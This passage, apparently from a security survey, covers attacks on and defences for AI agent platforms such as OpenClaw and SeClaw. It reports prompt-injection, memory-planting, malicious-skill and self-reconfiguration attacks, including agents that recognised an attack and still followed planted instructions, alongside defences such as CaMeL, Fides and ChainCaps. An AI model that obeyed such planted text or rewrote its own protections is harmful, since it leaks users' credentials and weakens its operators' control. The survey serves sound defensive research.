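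A smaller platform change would be to mask passwords in the log. All three platforms mask known credential formats on the screen but write the full values to the log file. If the user later asks the agent to read the log to find a fault, the passwords can appear in its reply. On SeClaw, which records more of each session, the outcome depended heavily on the model. On a scale where 1 is fully secure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on these log tasks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03.

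### When hardening makes a model worse

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw raised the success rate of attacks on persistent state from 53.3% to 61.7%, and of injected instructions from 58.0% to 71.0%. Both kinds of attack also succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.6 on SeClaw. Attacks on its persistent state succeeded in 19 of 60 tasks, up from six on OpenClaw, even though SeClaw's missing settings had made six of the tasks impossible.

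Niu and colleagues attribute the rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro to the form of SeClaw's tool calls. On OpenClaw the model wrote notifications as free text and tended to leave passwords out. On SeClaw it had to fill in a message field, and it put the real password there. This may explain some of the leaks, but it does not explain most of the rise in injected instructions, because in four of the five categories on that surface the attack changes a decision, an action or a target and does not depend on a password.

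For data crossing boundaries, the attack success rate is a poor guide. With Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 8.2% on OpenClaw to 17.1% on SeClaw, but SeClaw protected credentials much better by the benchmark's security score, which weights each leaked credential by its importance. That score improved from 0.67 to 0.94. If only 8.2% of the OpenClaw tasks had leaked anything, the score there could not have fallen below about 0.92, so the success rate must leave out many partial leaks.

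### Whether a better model is enough

Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw lowered the overall attack success rate from 69.7% to 21.9%. Keeping GPT-5.4 and moving to SeClaw lowered it by the same amount. In one task, a skill falsely claimed that an earlier security review had approved the display of raw passwords. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the trick and refused, while GPT-5.1-Codex and Gemini 3 Flash complied. For attacks that have to persuade the model, the choice of model can matter more than most of SeClaw's defences.

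On each platform, about one in five attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. On OpenClaw, 54 of the 89 successes came through add-ons, including the 20 plugin tasks in which the model had no chance to intervene. Claude Opus 4.6 was also worse than GPT-5.4 at avoiding harmful scripts inside skills. On NemoClaw, these attacks succeeded in 16 of 20 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.4. The user had asked the agent to run the script, and the script also did its advertised job, so an agent that faithfully follows requests is more likely to run it. Checking skills when they are installed, or limiting what their scripts can read, would not depend on the model recognizing the attack.

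SafeClawArena also uses fixed attacks that do not change after a refusal. A persistent attacker who adjusted them might succeed more than one time in five.

### Newer models and other platforms

Newer models have since replaced all five models tested in SafeClawArena. Several later benchmarks test some of these newer models, but with different attacks, so their rates do not show whether security has improved since June.

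*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 cases three times each. On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.7 and 75.6% with GPT-5.5. A language model judged the outcomes and agreed with fixed checks in about 90% of a sample, which is accurate enough for differences of this size. Configuration was the most vulnerable stage on every platform, a weakness that also appears in published advisories.

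Recognising an attack often did not prevent it. GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet 54.7% of the attacks succeeded. Attacks on the same model succeeded 12.6% of the time on another platform, Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because the platforms differ in how they show the model where a text came from and what the user has authorised, but they did not test this explanation separately.

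*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the platform in 208 scenarios about keeping one group's information from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed protected information in 61 scenarios on OpenClaw and 142 on Hermes. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 115 on Hermes and 86 on Codex. Comparing models only by name misses the effect of changing platforms, which can more than double the number of leaks.

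Li, Hu and colleagues tested the three SafeClawArena platforms again in October, together with others. Their RedClaw-Bench separates planting an instruction in a stored file from the harm that an already planted instruction causes. It also measures whether the agent completes the user's harmless task:

| Platform | Planting succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Planted instruction caused harm | Harmless tasks completed |
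|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |

These are averages over four models, or three for NemoClaw. SeClaw was much safer, but its agents completed only about half of the harmless tasks. In the planting tests, ZeroClaw, also built with security in mind, was nearly as useful as OpenClaw and blocked many more attacks. A platform can therefore improve security without losing as much usefulness as SeClaw does.

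The two benchmarks gave conflicting results on SeClaw's protection of stored files. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw did worse than OpenClaw on persistent state in SafeClawArena, but in RedClaw-Bench it cut successful planting from 54.7% to 16.7%. The tasks differ, and SeClaw's version or settings may also have changed.

RedClaw-Bench probably exaggerates the danger on OpenClaw, because the researchers kept only the AI-generated cases that had succeeded in a trial run with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenClaw. There may also be a conflict of interest, because SaFo-Lab publishes the benchmark's code and also makes SeClaw, and two of the benchmark's authors are affiliated with NVIDIA, which makes NemoClaw. Neither fact invalidates the results, but an independent replication would be useful.

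Claude Opus 5, the newest model in these comparisons, acted as a personal agent in *Multimodal-SEA* (November 2026), a benchmark of social engineering (manipulating a target through deception). GPT-5.4 played the attacker, and attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 34.8% against GLM 5.3 Flash. The lower rate is progress for operators who need fewer successful deceptions, but the benchmark doesn't measure the risk from plugins, which bypass the model.

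### Warnings in the prompt

Operators can also add warnings to the agent's standing instructions, which costs nothing and requires no new software. *AgentWorm* tested three sets of warnings on OpenClaw, based on templates and guides that OpenClaw users had published. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the agent's instruction file, ran a harmful action after a restart and spread to another agent.

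| Warnings | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| General caution about outside content and actions | 0.55 |
| The same, plus a rule to treat outside text as data | 0.53 |
| The same, plus a ban on changing configuration at an outsider's request | 0.37 |

The most specific warning helped most, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Each set was tested against only 60 attacks across four models, so the difference between 0.55 and 0.53 is a single attack. In the most common failure, the model read the warning and the planted instruction in the same file, gave them equal weight and followed the more concrete one. Rewording the warning does not give the model a way to tell which of the two the owner wrote.

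Restricting shell commands stopped every harmful action, so the overall success rate fell to zero. That figure is misleading, because attackers still changed the instruction file in 75% of attempts, compared with 79% without the restriction, and the attack still spread in 70%. OpenClaw writes files through a separate built-in tool that the command rules do not cover. Only OpenClaw's setting that runs tools in a container stopped all three stages.

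Few operators seem to use that setting. *AgentWorm* found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub in April 2026. None had the setting switched on, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required users to authenticate, but that does not help when the attack arrives in a message the agent is supposed to read. Public files are not a random sample of installations, but 36 of those collected were backups of configurations that people had used. Operators may avoid the setting partly because it is inconvenient. One reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on OpenClaw's approval prompts before going back to an older version.

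## Prototypes that put the check inside the platform

A warning in the prompt fails when the model cannot tell the owner's text from a stranger's. Code can keep the two apart if it handles them separately from the start. An ordinary platform uses one model to read everything and choose each next action. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, splits this work between two models. One writes a plan before the agent has opened any mail, and the other, which has no tools, reads the mail. According to Liu's summary, retrieved text cannot change the course of the program, and each value carries limits on where it may go.

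### A plan written before the mail is opened

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails is from a stranger and contains an instruction for the agent to forward the mailbox to an outside address.

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches three emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager.
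2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code in the platform, runs the first line. It stores the emails together with their origin and their permitted uses, such as who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the emails to the second model, which returns a summary. The stranger's text may distort the summary, but it cannot add a line to the program.
4. The summary inherits the limits of all three emails.
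5. Before the message leaves, the interpreter checks it against a policy. The recipient came from the user's request. The text came from the emails, so the manager must have the right to read all three. If not, the interpreter blocks the message.

A tool gateway would receive the same recipient and text at step 5, but it would have no record that the user chose the recipient or of which emails the text came from. CaMeL's interpreter has this information because it produced the values itself.

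The weekly report is a harder case, because the stranger's claim arrives in one session and causes harm in another. When the plan looks up the address in memory, the interpreter can stop the message only if the platform stored the note's origin with the note. If the platform instead pastes the memory file into the planning model's input as trusted text, the stranger influences the plan itself.

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, according to Singh and Srinivasa, while an undefended agent solved 84%. AgentDojo is an older type of benchmark that does not use a real platform.

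One drawback is that the planning model works without seeing any data. It has to write code that handles a tool's output before the output exists, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the default tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information, and that CaMeL needed it to reach reasonable usefulness. The paper describes adding the documentation as a modest, one-time job. That is plausible for a fixed set of tools, but less so for a user who keeps adding MCP servers.

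Planning gets much harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan for such tasks had 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo plans.

### Labels that follow the data

Fides, a design by Microsoft researchers, lets the model plan step by step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

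readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Before each tool call, the platform checks that any consequential action comes from trusted context and that everyone who will receive the data is on the data's list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dina may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both.

Under these rules alone, one untrusted email would make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. Fides therefore shows the planning model a variable name instead of the email, and the model can pass that name to a tool without reading the contents. If the plan depends on the contents, an isolated model can answer a narrow question about them, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. In the full design, code can restrict the answer to yes or no, so the sender can still cause a wrong answer but cannot insert an instruction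 into it.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner and 21 times against Fides with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded. These counts leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The checks also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
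|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that Fides completes on average 8% more tasks than an ordinary planner under the same checks. An operator switching from an unprotected agent would see task completion fall by 16 to 46 percentage points. Stronger models reduce this loss. Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with a weaker model, and both models are now old. But many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy forbids this, so a better model cannot complete those tasks unless somebody changes the policy.

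AgentFlow, an early version of Agenra, adds rules about the path that data has taken. *AgentFlow* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a customer record, summarises it and emails the summary to an outsider. Each step is legitimate, but a path rule can forbid the sequence unless a cleaning step comes in between. On 949 AgentDojo cases, each with an attack, AgentFlow lowered attack success from 33.0% to zero and raised the share of completed tasks from 46.7% to 63.3%. Completion rose partly because blocked attacks no longer distracted the agent. CaMeL's public code completed 60.1% of the same cases, but the setup differed, so this figure can't be compared with the 77%.

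A smaller test shows that AgentFlow needs information about what the user wants done with data, as well as where the data came from. On 12 travel cases, rules based on labels for the data's origin stopped every attack, but the agent completed only three of the user's tasks. Adding the history of the data did not change this. When the researchers also supplied permissions for the current task, the agent completed 11.

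### What an operator can add without the developers

Progent is a simpler system that checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, such as a rule that the agent may send mail only to listed recipients. Singh and Srinivasa cite Progent's revised AgentDojo evaluation, in which the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks, but rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack.

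*Progent* (2025) documents that an operator can run Progent as a model proxy by changing the address to which the platform sends model requests. Tool calls appear in the model's reply, so the proxy can also check calls to built-in tools, which never reach a tool gateway. It still receives no record of who supplied an argument, and a plugin that acts without a tool call bypasses it.

A language model can write Progent's rules for each request and update them as the agent works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the rules. In the safeguard Singh and Srinivasa describe, a solver (a program that checks logical constraints) verifies each update, and an update can only narrow the agent's permissions unless it is approved. The figures above come from a setting called Auto-Approve, so they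 do not measure how well people would judge requests for wider permissions.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, try to track data from outside. Their proxy sits between the agent and its MCP tools and gives each value a budget, the set of places it may still go. A tool can pass a budget on or shrink it, but never enlarge it:

budget(result) = tool's limit ∩ budget(input 1) ∩ budget(input 2) ∩ …

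If an agent may show a salary table only to the user but may send public news anywhere, a summary of both may go only to the user. The ChainCaps proxy therefore blocks an email containing the summary, even though the agent has permission to read the table and to send email. On 82 tasks with five models, ChainCaps lowered attack success rates from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of harmless tasks.

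Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to data movement that is visible to the proxy. The remaining attacks were concentrated in activity mostly hidden from it, such as scripts that the agent writes to run later and data that passes through shell commands. The proxy also cannot determine which passage in the model's input led to a particular argument, so it applies the restrictions attached to everything the model has read, much as ADEPT did with files.

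In Liu's tests on real MCP servers, ChainCaps stopped the agent from copying a secret to a forbidden file or web service. But once the agent had read the secret, ChainCaps also blocked it from saving or sending an unrelated note. When the secret's label was missing or wrong, the secret leaked.

| Design | Information it uses | Can an operator add it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A plan from the user's request; origin and permitted uses of each value | No, its planner and interpreter replace the platform's loop |
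| Fides | Integrity and permitted readers of each value | No, it needs a different planner |
| AgentFlow | Labels, the path of the data, permissions for the task | Only if the platform lets the operator wrap its tool calls |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | Yes, as a model proxy |
| ChainCaps | A budget for each value that passes through MCP tools | Yes, but not for built-in tools |

### Writing policies and answering prompts

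All five designs depend on someone describing what the agent may do. For ChainCaps, that person writes a manifest for each tool that states which data it supplies, where it can send data and what limits its results inherit. In one test, ChainCaps blocked all attacks and allowed all harmless tasks when experts wrote the manifests. It blocked 90.9% of attacks with manifests written from a checklist, but only 27.3% with naive manifests, which also led it to stop half of the harmless tasks.

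AgentFlow can check a policy for mistakes before anyone uses it. Its verifier found all 12 errors the researchers planted, such as an overly broad permission to release data, but it cannot determine which releases the user would want. On 200 open-ended everyday tasks, AgentFlow stopped every attack and completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended agent, but it blocked 319 tool calls. Many were blocked because permissions were missing for legitimate work, such as reading an inbox or changing a calendar.

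Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that writing a policy for each tool becomes impractical when users can install large numbers of third-party skills. Developers could ship a policy with each skill, but the operator would then have to trust a description from the party the policy should restrain.

A platform can ask the user when its policy does not determine whether to allow an action, and labels reduce how often it has to ask. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares label-tracking agents with an agent that requests approval for every consequential tool call. At the same task completion rate, that agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as the label-tracking agents. People may read approval requests more carefully when they see fewer of them, but the AgentDojo experiment did not test this.

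### Eight rules tested without a model

An attack test with a real model combines two questions: does the model attempt the forbidden action, and does the platform stop it? Liu separates them with a fixed program that always issues the forbidden request. The benchmark tests eight rules, which Liu calls invariants, for software that runs MCP-style tools:

1. A tool's description cannot grant authority.
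2. An approval counts only if the caller also has permission for the action.
3. The check applies to the resource that the call really affects.
4. Permissions belong to an identified caller, who may be acting for someone else.
5. Permissions have a limited scope and can expire or be withdrawn.
6. When the agent passes data by reference, the check uses the data's source label and the receiver's rules.
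7. Each refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. An approval applies to one exact request and works once.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Checks on the connection, with prompts approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| The same, with risky prompts declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| All eight rules | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

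Declining risky prompts stopped most attacks but also stopped ten legitimate workflows. The last row applies to both of Liu's designs, the gateway and the central program, so for these rules an operator gains more from a platform that supplies the necessary facts than from moving the check inside it.

Liu also removed checks one at a time. Six more attacks succeeded without the check that compares calls with permissions, and one succeeded without the check that an approval works only once. Removing some other checks changed nothing in the 18 cases because a later check caught the attack, so Liu wrote separate tests to confirm that the removed checks mattered too.

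Tests with live models gave less clear results. On 24 AgentDojo tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved the attacker's goal four times without protection, and the two full designs blocked all ten of its attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol received the planted text in 141 of 144 sessions but never attempted the attack, so its sessions did not test the checks.

The checks still prevented agents from completing some tasks. In a follow-up with three other models and no planted text, unprotected agents completed 68 of 69 tasks, while agents using the two designs completed 60 of 68 and 59 of 67. Liu took the permissions from the benchmark's solutions. A real operator has no such solutions and would have to guess which actions a task needs.

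### Memory, add-ons, logs and resumed sessions

Audits also point to four changes that the five designs only partly cover: memory that records where its contents came from and can be rolled back, signed add-ons, a log that the agent cannot rewrite, and sessions that verify what they load.

OpenClaw records the origin of what it stores in memory, which is a working example of provenance. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a platform that gives all content an integrity level and logs each step before carrying it out, so that it can later roll it back. Rollback alone may help little, since SeClaw's restorable copies of memory barely reduced attacks in SafeClawArena.

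Systems that track labels can also lose them when an agent saves data to memory. Both AgentFlow and ChainCaps can clear their tracking state between tasks, because otherwise old labels restrict unrelated work. In ChainCaps, this cut the rate of wrongful blocks on difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%. But a note in a memory file remains after the reset. If the platform does not store the label with the note, it will treat the stranger's claim as clean data the next morning. Qu and colleagues therefore require labels on sensitive data to persist across sessions, and in the weekly report example, labels of origin must persist too.

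A signature on an add-on would let the platform reject a package that someone altered after publication, or one from an unknown publisher. It would not show that the publisher is honest. Qu and colleagues set the stricter requirement that a skill do nothing beyond its declared function. Their example of a violation is an image generator that secretly reads the user's login key. A scan may overlook the code that reads the key, and a sandbox stops it only if the key is outside the skill's permitted files. None of the five prototypes enforces Qu and colleagues' requirement, because they all assume that tools behave as described.

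*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a control service, separate from the agents, that logs each decision with the event, the rule it applied, the outcome and the evidence. An agent without access to that service cannot edit the log with its own file tools. An append-only log would also prevent the service from changing old entries. Liu's runtime links each refusal to the request that caused it, but it keeps its log in its own memory, and Liu does not claim that the log resists tampering. After 1,000 workflows, that log had 10,003 entries, so an operator also needs a plan for storing or deleting them.

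Liu's work on paused approvals shows how a platform could verify a session when it resumes. The runtime seals the pending request with a cryptographic code that covers the caller, the exact action, an expiry time and a single-use number. When the answer arrives, the runtime checks the seal and the current permissions, then marks the number as used before acting. In Liu's tests, this stopped altered, transferred and repeated approvals. The method covers a single approval within one running process, not a whole transcript, and does not survive a crash.

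A similar seal on transcripts would expose forged records like those in Li and colleagues' audit, but it would not expose hostile text that the platform had recorded correctly. For example, an email that misled the agent would stay in the transcript with a valid seal.

### Correct actions based on false information

Even if a platform tracks every value, its agent could still act on a false belief. Qu and colleagues include this problem in their four-part definition of a secure agent. *Instruction integrity* means that every action traces back to a user's instruction. *Data flow integrity* means that data goes only where its origin allows. *Tool integrity* means that add-ons do only what they declare. *Judgement integrity* means that hostile content does not distort the agent's decisions. Qu and colleagues argue that these four parts are sufficient because at each step an agent reasons, constructs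 an action or executes one, and the four parts cover every way to corrupt these steps.

They graded CaMeL and five defences for OpenClaw against this definition. "Full" means the design provably enforces the property, and "partial" means it has a relevant mechanism that an attacker could bypass.

| Defence | Instructions | Data flow | Judgement | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
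| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SeClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

CaMeL controls how the agent builds its tool calls but trusts add-ons. The OpenClaw defences mostly confine or scan add-ons, and rely mainly on filters and rules of thumb to control tool calls. An operator would need both kinds of protection. The grades come from analysing the designs, not from testing them with attacks, and "partial" covers a wide range. SeClaw has the same grade in every column, although in SafeClawArena it helped greatly with some models and not at all with others.

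No defence in the table fully protects judgement. Qu and colleagues define this property with a test. Let q be the user's question, d the material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. An attacker adds text δ that would not change the answer of a correct reasoner, such as a sentence in a scientific paper that praises the paper. The decision should then stay the same:

J(q, d with δ added) = J(q, d).

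The test works better for flattery and pressure than for false facts. If an email states a wrong delivery address and the agent has no other source, even a careful reasoner might believe it. The added text then changes which answer counts as correct, so the test no longer applies.

Provenance still helps with a false address, because the platform can recognise that the address came from a stranger and ask the user before sending anything there. It helps less when the user asks for a judgement about the material. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the isolated model to return an empty summary. The plan doesn't change, the empty summary goes to the manager the user named, and every policy check passes. A stricter policy could require the summary to come from trusted data, but this would block every honest summary of an outside email as well as the empty one.

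## Published advisories for deployed platforms

Designs such as CaMeL and Fides protect an agent only if the platform's code performs its checks correctly. In deployed platforms, some checks have been missing or faulty, and developers have published advisories about them. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, by the part of the platform that contained the fault. The February column covers an earlier set of 190 advisories.

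| Part of OpenClaw | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to OpenClaw's Gateway process | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Containers | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's input | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
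| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

The command policy determines which shell commands may run without the owner's approval. Tool dispatch passes the model's tool calls to the browser, the file system and other tools.

### What the counts measure

OpenClaw's Gateway process connects all the other parts, so a fault there can expose any of them. It also had the largest number of serious advisories, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Its proportion of serious advisories, though, was barely higher than that of the containers, where 16 of 39 were rated critical or high.

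Advisory counts are a poor measure of risk because they depend on where people looked. Researchers filed 73 advisories for OpenClaw up to February 16 as part of a coordinated audit, and another 150 in the last twelve days of that month. The increase came from more people reading OpenClaw's public code, which had collected over 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks, rather than from a matching rise in risk. The command policy's share of advisories fell from 24.2% to 16.4% even though researchers found 31 more faults in it.

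Advisories also tend to cover faults that a developer can repair in a particular piece of code. In SafeClawArena, malicious plugins succeeded in every task on OpenClaw, yet plugins and skills account for only 6% of the advisories.

A malicious skill that posed as a tool for financial data avoided the platform's checks altogether. Its instructions led the agent to tell the user to install an extra program, which was malware. Because the user ran the program, the command policy had no command to check, and a sandbox around OpenClaw would not have contained the malware. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing and signing skills before distribution, and marking third-party instructions in the model's input.

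### The same check written many times

OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging services, and each connection has its own code for checking whether a sender is on the owner's list of approved people. In 13 of the 35 channel advisories in the February set, that code accepted a name that the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, a stranger could pass the check by adopting an approved person's display name. The affected services also give each account a permanent identifier, which the code could have checked instead.

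Existing tests did not catch this because they checked only that the feature worked, without checking whether it was safe. One Telegram test confirmed that OpenClaw accepted approved usernames, and since the fix it confirms that OpenClaw rejects them.

In ten other channel advisories, the code accepted incoming requests without properly verifying their signatures. The remaining 12 concerned leaked credentials and injected text. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 name faults. An operator could not easily have added that function from outside the platform, because a model proxy receives a message only after the platform has accepted its sender.

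The command policy had a different recurring fault. It allowed or blocked commands based on their text, but the shell could interpret that text differently or run another program inside an approved one. Researchers found several ways around the policy, and the developers fixed each one separately.

OpenClaw passed container settings to Docker, the program that runs the containers, without checking them. Someone who could change the settings could give a container access to the host. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests how little checking there had been. An operator can avoid this flaw by creating the container separately, with settings the agent cannot access.

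### Small faults that combine

Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw checks trust separately at each *call site*, a place in the code where one component calls another. Each check relies on assumptions about what the other components have already verified. They show the danger with a chain of three faults:

1. The code for outgoing messages accepted any address for OpenClaw's Gateway process, including an attacker's server.
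2. A tool available to the model accepted such addresses too. The connection carried an access token, so a steered model could deliver the token to the attacker.
3. Anyone with the token could change the list of commands that run without approval, because the platform treated the right to run commands as including the right to change that list.

The advisories were each rated moderate or high, but together the faults let an attacker go from steering a tool call to running any command on the user's machine. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed the chain from the patches. A firewall that limited the platform to known servers would have kept the token from leaving, but it could not have stopped someone who already had the token and network access from changing the list.

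Local patches broke this chain. The argument against relying on them is that each one corrects a single assumption and leaves similar ones elsewhere that could form part of another chain. The recurring name faults support this argument but do not show that another complete chain exists.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single policy boundary, which they did not build. Every request between components would carry a record of who started it, and one check would decide whether that person or agent may run the requested command. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. A mistake in the shared check would affect every component, but developers would have one check to review instead of dozens.

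Before a patch, OpenClaw stored a message from one agent to another in the same form as a message from the user, because model providers expect user and assistant messages to alternate. An attacker who influenced one agent could therefore give another agent what looked like the user's instructions. The patch keeps the required form but records the message's origin in a separate field. It also adds a short note to the model's input and excludes such messages from the material the platform uses to build memories. A model proxy can read the note, but before the patch it could not distinguish another agent's messages from the user's.

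### Settings that a steered model could rewrite

OpenClaw soon published two more advisories about protections that an agent could switch off. An agent working for the owner can use a tool to change the configuration of OpenClaw's Gateway process. Because a prompt injection may steer the model in such a session, the tool has a guard meant to reject changes to protected settings.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), OpenClaw's guard did not cover several settings, including those for sandbox policy, plugin activation, login and encryption, MCP servers, and file protections. A steered model could save changes to any of these. OpenClaw fixed the fault in version 2026.4.20. The advisory lists the severity as medium, but its score of 7.1 out of 10 falls in the high range.

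Version 2026.4.23 repaired the same guard again. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the developers' hand-maintained list of forbidden settings had not kept up as the configuration grew. The model could still change settings for memory, network traffic, running commands and forwarding credentials, and those changes could survive a restart.

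The new guard blocks changes by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised. It lets the model change only a few listed settings, such as some prompt and model options, and blocks changes to all others, including settings that developers add later without updating the guard.

An operator could have made the configuration file read-only, but that would also have blocked the owner's changes. A model proxy could have refused every call to the tool, or kept its own list of safe settings. For either proxy measure, the operator would have had to know, before any advisory appeared, that the built-in guard was incomplete. The developers are better placed to maintain a list of safe settings because they know which settings each release adds.

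The repaired guard stops the model from changing most settings, so the owner has to change them another way. That is a reasonable trade for settings that people rarely alter, but the guard still does not determine whether the owner or a stranger's text prompted a change.

### Gaps that open when an operator adds a proxy

Operators often put a *reverse proxy* in front of OpenClaw so that they can reach it remotely. The proxy receives requests from the network and passes them to OpenClaw, often after adding encryption or a login. OpenClaw then receives every request from the proxy instead of the original sender. If the proxy runs on the same machine as OpenClaw, requests from the internet can look as if they came from that machine.

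OpenClaw trusted local connections more than outside ones. According to *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, all outside connections could count as local if OpenClaw ran behind a reverse proxy that the operator had not configured it to recognize. Those connections could then bypass the login and have new devices approved automatically. The fix treats a connection as outside if it carries the headers that proxies normally add and the operator has not listed the proxy as trusted. OpenClaw also logs a warning.

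Repairing one call site is not enough, because the same assumption also existed in the code for BlueBubbles, a service that connects OpenClaw to iMessage. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes how that code accepted any request from the local machine without requiring the configured password. When the code ran behind a reverse proxy, an outsider could send messages to the agent without the password.

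An operator can also let the proxy handle the login and pass the user's identity to OpenClaw in a header, a short field attached to the request. GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) covers setups where the proxy runs on the same machine as OpenClaw. Another local program with access to OpenClaw's port could impersonate a user by sending a forged header. The fault has a severity score of 8.8, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.18.

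OpenClaw now rejects local proxies for this kind of login by default. Operators can re-enable them, but OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* warns that any local process able to connect can then impersonate the proxy. That could include a shell command run by the agent, since OpenClaw runs such commands on the host by default. It is safer to put the proxy on another machine and allow only that machine to connect.

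Two more advisories concern checks that became weaker behind a trusted proxy. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* describes a missing check on which website had opened a connection, which could let a hostile page obtain administrator rights and read the configuration. OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* describes how OpenClaw could accept a false network address from a sender.

GitLab's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) explains how an outgoing proxy could disable a protection in OpenClaw's web tools. Before opening a page, the tools look up its network address, check that it is not on the internal network, and then connect only to that address. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the domain name could change the address between the check and the connection. When the operator configured an outgoing proxy, the proxy could connect to a different address from the one OpenClaw had checked. Version 2026.3.2 fixed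 this.

Adding a proxy changes information that the platform's own checks rely on, so operators need to retest those checks afterwards. These faults are not a reason to avoid proxies, because the OpenClaw faults have patches and a proxy can enforce the internal-address rule itself.

Attackers can also compromise the proxy itself. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) reports that attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used model proxy, in March 2026. The malicious packages were available for about forty minutes, and the security firm CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed.

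### A flaw that a login in front can contain

Flowise, an open-source platform for building agents, had a function that took the settings for an MCP server and executed them as program code. Anyone who could reach that function could run commands on the machine without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-59528, received the maximum severity score of 10, and attackers have exploited it.

The security firm VulnCheck estimated that 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise installations were reachable from the internet, according to *Why Production AI Agent Endpoints Need an API Gateway* (nate, 2026), a post on the blog of Zuplo, which sells API gateways. The estimate counts all exposed installations, whether or not they ran a vulnerable version. Many had no login configured.

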